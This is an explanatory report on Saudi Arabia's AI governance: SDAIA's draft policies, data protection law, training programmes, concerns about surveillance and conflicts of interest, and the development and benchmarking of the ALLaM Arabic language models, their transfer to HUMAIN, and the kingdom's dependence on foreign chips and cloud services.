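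Approval before release is a serious safeguard if the regulator has enough skilled staff to question a developer's tests. Otherwise it becomes a formality or delays useful products. It would also give SDAIA some control over foreign models, though little over open models that people had already downloaded.

The policy was not yet in force on 8 September, when the OECD's *Responsible AI Policy* (2026) listed it as binding but "proposed or under development". According to the entry, further regulations and compliance mechanisms are expected to make the policy more enforceable. Six days later, Alghamdi listed a framework for responsible-use policy among the initiatives Saudi Arabia had launched that year, Al-Eqtisadiah reported. He was most likely referring to the draft.

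#### The draft "AI first" policy

In late June 2026 SDAIA opened another draft policy for comment, this one meant to encourage the use of AI. The "AI first" policy would require public bodies to consider AI when they plan work, staffing, services and purchases. SDAIA only recommends it to the private sector and to companies in which the state owns shares.

Under the draft, officials should use AI where they have shown that it is suitable and worthwhile, not by default as the name suggests. The principles include gradual adoption and "value before technology". SDAIA says it wants to move agencies beyond trials and AI projects that exist only for show.

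The policy still appeared unfinished in September, when SDAIA's chief strategy officer, Abdullah Alkhodairi, said Saudi Arabia was moving toward an AI-first approach (Asharq Al-Awsat, *DeepFest Highlights Saudi Arabia's Next Phase of AI Adoption on Third Day*, 2026).

If the draft requiring ministries to consider AI everywhere takes effect before the draft Responsible AI Policy, which would require testing of high-risk systems, ministries could put many such systems into use under voluntary rules. It would be safer to finish the Responsible AI Policy first, at least for systems that make decisions about individuals.

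### The Personal Data Protection Law

The Personal Data Protection Law binds organisations that handle personal data, and its grace period ended in September 2024. SDAIA can issue a warning or a fine of up to 5 million riyals (about $1.3 million), and repeat offenders may face double that amount. A person who discloses sensitive data for personal gain or to harm someone can go to prison for up to two years.

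Under the law, SDAIA's president, Alghamdi, also appoints the committees that hear violations, and he or his delegate approves their decisions. These powers over companies are more direct than anything in the ethics principles. A penalised party can appeal to a court.

The law also covers public bodies, with exceptions. They can process personal data without consent for security purposes or to meet judicial requirements. They can also collect data from someone other than the person concerned, or reuse it for a new purpose, on grounds that include security and the public interest. Many countries exempt police and intelligence work from parts of their privacy laws. The effect of such exceptions depends on who can review their use, and SDAIA is the supervisor under the Saudi law.

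### ICAIRE and the SAMAI training programme

ICAIRE works mainly on advice and research. Its tasks include raising awareness of AI ethics and advising on AI policy in line with UNESCO's recommendations, according to Riyadh Daily's *SDAIA Supports Saudi Arabia's Leadership in Shaping Global AI Ethics*. UNESCO recognises it as a Category 2 centre, which is not legally part of the organisation. That status gives ICAIRE international standing but no authority to investigate a Saudi ministry or company.

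SAMAI, the national training programme, aimed to train one million Saudis in AI. Alghamdi said in September 2026 that more than 1.2 million people had taken part, and Al-Eqtisadiah's report calls them graduates. That would be about one in sixteen Saudi citizens.

The next day the same newspaper quoted SDAIA's spokesman as saying that the effort to train a million Saudis had reached more than 120,000 trainees, about 58% of them women. The figures differ by a factor of ten, so one may be a slip or a misprint. They could also count different things, such as all participants and those who completed a particular course.

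Even if the 1.2 million figure is right, it counts the people the programme reached and doesn't measure their skills. Neither report gives the length of the course or any test results. Broad training can still be useful, since a clerk who knows that a chatbot invents facts will check its answers. But the figure doesn't show whether the kingdom has the 20,000 specialists targeted in its 2020 strategy. A follow-up programme, SAMAI 2, is closer to that goal because it aims to train specialists for energy, health, industry, education and agriculture. The number of trainees who find work in those fields would be a better measure than enrolment.

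### Surveillance and SDAIA's independence

The main objection to this system is that SDAIA regulates the use of data while running many of the state's data systems. It runs the national login and the government cloud, and has worked with the Interior Ministry on Baseer, a platform that analyses video to monitor crowds during the Hajj pilgrimage. Crowd monitoring can save lives at the Hajj, where crushes have killed many people, but the same technology can help the police follow individuals.

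Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International have documented long prison sentences in Saudi Arabia for peaceful posts online. In August 2022 an appeals court sentenced Salma al-Shehab, a doctoral student at the University of Leeds, to 34 years over her activity on Twitter. Courts later reduced the sentence, and the authorities released her in February 2025. If the security services used SDAIA's systems to identify critics, those people could face similar punishment. Al-Shehab's case concerned posts on a social network, so it is not evidence that SDAIA supplied data to prosecutors.

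Rights groups have raised a similar concern about data storage. In 2021 Access Now, Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and others urged Google to halt its plan for a cloud region in Saudi Arabia because they feared the government could access users' data. Google opened the region in 2023.

SDAIA's ethics principles prohibit social scoring, and they allow developers to design systems that profile particular people or groups only with a chief data officer's approval or under a sector regulator's code of conduct. But in a government body, that officer heads the body's own data office, so an official in a security agency could approve the agency's own profiling system.

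One practical reason to combine the two roles is that staff who run large systems understand how those systems fail. But European Union law requires privacy regulators to be independent, because an agency has a reason to be lenient when it regulates itself.

The draft Responsible AI Policy could make the conflict worse. It covers all government bodies, which appears to include SDAIA, so the agency would accredit the safety tests of its own high-risk systems and decide whether to suspend those systems. An independent body with access to SDAIA's systems and the power to publish its findings would be a much better check, and the government could create one without taking the operating work away from SDAIA.

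## National capability and Arabic language models

Alghamdi told a ministerial session at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi on 19 February 2026 that Saudi Arabia was establishing AI as a trusted national capability. The rules that SDAIA writes belong to only one of the three pillars he named, according to reports in Okaz (2026) and Asharq Al-Awsat:

- **People:** preparing Saudis to work with AI, mainly through the SAMAI training programme.
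- **A national AI ecosystem:** digital infrastructure that lets each sector adopt AI, including specialised data centres built through HUMAIN.
- **Governance:** a framework in line with international standards, with two national indices that track how well government bodies manage data and how ready they are for AI.

Five months earlier, the communications ministry (MCIT) had named global alliances, smart infrastructure and talent as its own three pillars in *Saudi Arabia's Intelligent Era* (2025). Both lists include people and computers, but Alghamdi's has governance instead of global alliances.

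### Statements on sovereignty and Arabic AI

Sovereign AI, a theme of the New Delhi summit, means a state's control over the data, computers, models and skills its AI depends on. The Institute of South Asian Studies (ISAS) in Singapore describes sovereignty in this context as the capacity to build and run models with domestic data and computing, and so to depend less on outsiders.

Alghamdi's reported remarks came close to this idea, but neither newspaper reports that he used the word "sovereignty" or discussed foreign suppliers. In a statement on the summit's declaration, he said investing in people and "developing national competencies" were central to the Saudi approach, according to GCC Business News' *Saudi Arabia supports New Delhi AI Declaration; Drives Vision 2030*.

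Alghamdi gave an economic reason for national capability at a 2024 conference on Saudi-British trade. According to Zawya, he said that leading in AI was "not only about national pride" but about a lasting competitive advantage, which he called an urgent necessity. This is a reason to be good at AI, but not necessarily to build it domestically, because a country could gain the advantage while buying every chip and most of its models abroad.

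Alghamdi made his clearest statement on Arabic models in August 2025, when HUMAIN launched the chatbot HUMAIN Chat. He praised it as reflecting the crown prince's wish to enrich the internet with Arabic content, and invited people around the world to use it and help improve it, according to MEA Tech Watch's *SDAIA Chief Praises Launch of HUMAIN Chat, Saudi Arabia's Arabic AI App* (2025).

Other people have spoken more directly about dependence on foreign technology. In EnterpriseAM's *Humain CEO Tareq Amin on Saudi's AI transformation*, Amin, HUMAIN's chief executive, said the company grew out of a wish for Saudi Arabia to build its own AI infrastructure and not rely on technology from elsewhere. When SDAIA put its ALLaM language model on IBM's platform in May 2024, the SDAIA official in the announcement was Esam Al-Wagait, the NIC director. Asharq Al-Awsat's *SDAIA Lists ALLaM 7B Arabic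 Language Model on Hugging Face* attributes the statements about the release of a small, downloadable version to SDAIA as an institution. Alghamdi may have discussed foreign dependence in remarks that these outlets did not carry, but the published statements on it come more from HUMAIN than from him.

### Why general models can serve Arabic badly

More than 400 million people use Arabic every day, according to *Jais 3* (2026), a technical report on a rival family of Arabic models from Abu Dhabi. But there is much less Arabic text to train on than one would expect from the number of speakers. SDAIA's researchers had about 4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English, but collected only 270 billion tokens of natural Arabic, about one-fifteenth as much, according to *ALLaM* (Bari, Alnumay and colleagues, 2024). Much of the Arabic on the web is also classical, religious or news writing,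 so the training text includes relatively little everyday language.

The way a model splits words can make this worse. A tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, learns its pieces from sample text. If the sample is mostly English, common English words become single tokens while Arabic words break into letters or even bytes. A model that can read 4,000 tokens at once would fit about 2,700 words at 1.5 tokens per word, but only 800 at five tokens per word. Training and replies also take more computation, because the model must process more tokens for the same sentence.

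Dialect is a separate problem. Arabic speakers write formal texts in Modern Standard Arabic but speak Gulf, Egyptian, Levantine, Maghrebi and other varieties, which they increasingly type in Latin letters. A model that processes newspaper articles well may therefore make mistakes with text messages written in dialect.

Translation provides more Arabic text, but it can carry over English assumptions. The Jais team found a translated arithmetic question about a child who copies out the alphabet several times. The official answer was 130, based on the 26-letter English alphabet. An Arabic reader would count 28 letters and get 140.

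These problems measurably affected recent general models. *Jais 3* cites a test in which Meta's Llama 3.3 70B was 14.7 percentage points less accurate in Arabic than in English. The gap was 7.8 points for Google's Gemma 3 27B and 6.9 for Alibaba's Qwen3 32B. (The "B" stands for billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.) The gap therefore depends heavily on how much Arabic a developer chose to include.

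### How SDAIA built ALLaM

The 2024 ALLaM paper, from SDAIA's National Center for AI, describes four models. Three, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, started from Llama 2, which Meta had released for download. The fourth, also with 7 billion parameters, was trained from scratch.

The researchers first trained a tokenizer on Arabic and added its new tokens to Llama 2's vocabulary. A language model represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers that it learns in training, and the new tokens had none. Random numbers would have worked, but slowly. Instead, the team cut each new token into the pieces that the old tokenizer would have produced and averaged their vectors:

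new vector = (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₖ) / k

Here v₁ to vₖ are the existing vectors for the k old pieces. This gave the model a rough starting point for each Arabic word, and it learned much faster.

A model that trains only on a new language tends to forget the old one, so the team tried six mixtures of Arabic and English and settled on 45% Arabic and 55% English. Half of the Arabic was machine-translated from English. Adding this translated text made training more stable and helped the model keep its English. The 7B and 13B models trained on 1.2 trillion tokens of this mixture, and the 70B model trained on up to 600 billion. The from-scratch model first trained on 4 trillion tokens of English, because small trials with both languages from the start had gone badly.

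The team then taught the models to follow instructions. Its first collection had 12 million examples, but a stricter selection half that size worked about as well and saved time and money.

In the last step, the researchers tuned ALLaM on human preferences. They gathered 25,854 prompts, each with an accepted and a rejected answer, and generated more rejected answers to reach about 245,000 examples. People checked the accepted answers. The researchers used direct preference optimisation, which makes accepted answers more likely and rejected ones less likely, while penalising large departures from the earlier model. The prompts covered ethical dilemmas, religion, human rights and Middle Eastern culture, so this step gave SDAIA's staff a direct say in how ALLaM would answer on contested subjects.

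On ArabicMMLU, a set of school and university exam questions in Arabic, the 70B model scored 75.9%, compared with 40.8% for the Llama 2 chat model of the same size. Its score on the English equivalent also rose, from 61.2% to 75.4%. The smaller models improved in Arabic but did somewhat worse in English on one test of language understanding, while the largest improved in both languages.

The comparison with newer models needs more care. Llama 3 70B scored only 36.3% on ArabicMMLU in the paper, below the 8B version's 54.0%, yet it scored 60.1% on a translated Arabic exam. The low score seems more likely to reflect a fault in the test set-up than weaker knowledge in the larger model. In a separate test of Arabic conversation judged by GPT-4, ALLaM 70B scored 8.19 out of 10 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 8.12. This was a respectable result for a state agency in 2024, though GPT-3.5 was already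 an old model.

### ALLaM and its rivals in 2026

The best current comparison is in *Jais 3*, published in November 2026. Its authors tested a 7B version of ALLaM alongside their own models and general ones. Some of the results, in per cent:

| Test | ALLaM 7B | Jais 3 7B | Gemma 4 12B | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArabicMMLU (exam questions) | 71.2 | 85.2 | 84.1 | 93.9 |
| Maths from the Saudi aptitude test | 38.4 | 96.4 | 98.0 | 98.6 |
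| Arabic-specific instructions | 18.9 | 91.6 | 75.3 | 84.2 |
| Arab cultural common sense | 77.7 | 84.9 | 87.0 | 93.8 |
| Grammar and vowel marks | 67.5 | 93.2 | 93.0 | 95.4 |
| Checking claims against the Qur'an and Hadith | 78.4 | 74.9 | 67.5 | 74.0 |

ALLaM 7B is far behind on almost everything, including Arabic grammar. It leads only on the religious test, where it beat even GPT-5.6 Sol, by ten of the 231 questions left after faulty ones were removed. This is still some evidence that careful selection of local material can help a small model in a narrow field.

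The comparison puts ALLaM at a disadvantage in two ways. The Jais team wrote the test of Arabic-specific instructions and trained its models for that kind of task. The newer models also reason at length before they answer, which helps greatly in maths, but ALLaM 7B has no such mode. Still, a ministry choosing a model in late 2026 would have little reason to care why ALLaM, the older model, was weaker.

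Small models scored much closer together in an earlier ranking. In *Are Arabic Benchmarks Reliable?*, AlQadi, Alzubaidi and colleagues (2026) gave ALLaM 7B an average of 56.5 across 14 tests, close to Jais 2 8B (57.9) and Qwen3.5 9B (56.3). The much larger Jais 2 70B came first with 65.8. The researchers work at Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, which makes the competing Falcon models.

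The two studies report very different results on one test. ALLaM 7B scored 35.8% on cultural common sense in the institute's ranking and 77.7% in *Jais 3*. The institute compared the probabilities a model gives to each listed answer, while the Jais team let the model write freely and had another AI model grade the reply. Qwen3.5 9B's score also nearly doubled, from 44.0% to 80.4%, so the method probably explains most of the difference. Using the *Jais 3* scores for that test would raise ALLaM's average by three points and put it ahead of Jais 2 8B, so small gaps on these leaderboards are not a good basis for choosing a model.

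Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic* (2025), an American leaderboard, also ranked open models built for Arabic below general ones. It suggested age as a possible reason, since the newest family of open Arabic models it tested dated from October 2024. It later reported a bug in its first version.

None of these figures is for ALLaM 34B, the model behind HUMAIN Chat. *UI-Level Evaluation of ALLaM 34B* (Nacar, 2025) tested it through the chatbot, running 23 prompts five times each and using three AI models as judges. The model averaged 4.74 out of 5 for standard Arabic and 4.21 for dialects. A lower score for dialects was expected, but 23 prompts are too few to rank the model against others. Outsiders would need access to the model itself, or at least a large paid test, to tell whether it has caught up.

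### What passed to HUMAIN

Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman launched HUMAIN on 12 May 2025. He chairs the company, whose remit included Arabic language models from the start, according to Saudi Gazette's *Crown Prince launches HUMAIN, new PIF-owned AI company to drive global innovation* (2025). SDAIA's role was not yet clear, but Middle East AI News' *Saudi Arabia creates future AI powerhouse called Humain* listed the authority as a likely technology partner, alongside Google Cloud and Microsoft.

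By August, HUMAIN had absorbed SDAIA's model development team and taken over both the development and sale of ALLaM, according to Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN to launch a powerful new Arabic AI model suite*. The same article describes ALLaM 34B as a new model that HUMAIN trained from scratch, while Nacar describes it as part of the family that SDAIA introduced and HUMAIN adopted. Both could be partly right if SDAIA's former staff did the work, but public accounts do not make clear who began it, how many people moved, or on what terms.

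The Saudi Company for Artificial Intelligence (SCAI), which Alghamdi had chaired, also became part of HUMAIN, according to an announcement on its website. SCAI was already a subsidiary of the Public Investment Fund, as Fast Company Middle East noted, so SDAIA did not lose an asset, but the company had been Alghamdi's known link to the commercial side.

HUMAIN Chat opened to the public on 25 August 2025. Later that year the Interior Ministry gave its employees access to it through the ministry's own digital platform, and the announcement on Zawya described ALLaM as a model "launched by HUMAIN". But in April 2026 Microsoft's model catalogue still listed a 7B ALLaM model under SDAIA's name.

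SDAIA kept its regulatory role and still runs the government's own computing. It measures ministries' AI readiness with an index described in Asharq Al-Awsat's *SDAIA Launches 'National AI Index' to Measure Saudi Govt Readiness*. Its cloud, Deem, has grown to connect more than 190 government bodies and 260 data centres, according to an OECD report that Okaz covered.

The transfer removed one conflict of interest but created another. SDAIA no longer regulates a leading model that it also sells. However, if the draft Responsible AI Policy takes effect, SDAIA may have to review HUMAIN's safety tests, and Alghamdi would be judging a company whose chairman he answers to.

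### Which layers the state controls

Saudi Arabia's early ALLaM models depended largely on American technology. They started from Meta's Llama 2, were trained on between 128 and 1,024 Nvidia A100 chips for an estimated 5 million chip-hours in total, and reached customers through IBM and Microsoft.

| Layer | Who controls it | What a foreign party could do |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic data and tuning | The Saudi developer | Very little |
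| Base model | The developer of the original, until release | Withhold later versions |
| Chips | American companies and the US government | Block new sales and support |
| Site and electricity | The Saudi state | Very little |
| Cloud service | The American provider, under Saudi and US law | Suspend the service or disclose data |

Relying on Meta's base model is less of a weakness than it looks, because Meta cannot take back a released copy and the Saudi team can change the model's answers through further training. But the team inherits the original's faults and depends on the release of a better free model for its next version. Training from scratch, as HUMAIN reportedly did with ALLaM 34B, removes the reliance on an outside base model but not the reliance on others at other layers of the system.

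Chips are the hardest dependence to escape. If Washington stopped exports, the chips already in Riyadh would keep working, but the developer could not replace them or add more, and its models would fall behind within a few years. The US government relaxed its chip export rules for Gulf states around HUMAIN's launch, as The Decoder's *Saudi Arabia founds AI company "Humain"* reported, but another administration could tighten them. HUMAIN has since become more dependent through a deal for more than 18,000 Nvidia chips and a $10 billion agreement with AMD, according to Al Majalla's *HUMAIN*. The kingdom's plan for more than 14 gigawatts of computing capacity would need far more chips. Alswaha presented that plan in Silicon Valley, according to Arab News' *Kingdom seeks to attract AI companies with computing capacity, capital, market access* (2026).

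The word "sovereign" can mislead most when it is applied to the cloud layer. In a May 2026 press release carried by AAP, HUMAIN described Amazon's planned Saudi cloud region as "sovereign-by-design". Saudi courts and inspectors can reach data stored on servers in the country, but the data also remains within reach of American ones, because US law can oblige American providers to produce data they hold abroad. A ministry that wanted to avoid this could run the model on SDAIA's Deem cloud, which would still depend on imported chips.

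HUMAIN is also preparing to sell shares to the public, and Amin has said he wants to list it in both Saudi Arabia and New York by 2029, according to Fortune (2026). The state could keep a majority, but a New York listing would bring in outside shareholders and subject the company to American disclosure rules.

Almost no country can fully control every layer, so a more useful aim is to avoid depending on a single supplier who could stop the service overnight. Saudi Arabia is fairly well placed by that standard. It has the data, the power, a state cloud and a team that can train models, and it could move a model from one provider to another.

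### The draft Global AI Hub Law

Saudi Arabia also wants other countries to store data and run AI in the kingdom, and those countries would then face the same problem. The draft Global AI Hub Law is meant to reassure them by letting foreign law apply to data in Saudi data centres. The draft came from the Communications, Space and Technology Commission, the telecoms and technology regulator, not from SDAIA. The commission opened a consultation on it in April 2025.

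The draft defines three kinds of "data embassy". In a private hub, a foreign government has sole use of a facility, where its own law applies. In an extended hub, an approved operator runs the facility under the foreign country's law, by agreement with Saudi Arabia. In a virtual hub, a provider in the kingdom stores its customers' content under the law of a designated foreign state, whose courts can issue orders to the provider.

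A guest country would gain legal but not physical control, because its servers would still use Saudi electricity inside Saudi borders. It would also depend on the kingdom to honour the agreement in a dispute. The draft would probably narrow the reach of Alghamdi's agency, SDAIA, because data under a foreign country's privacy law would largely fall outside the Saudi privacy law that SDAIA enforces.
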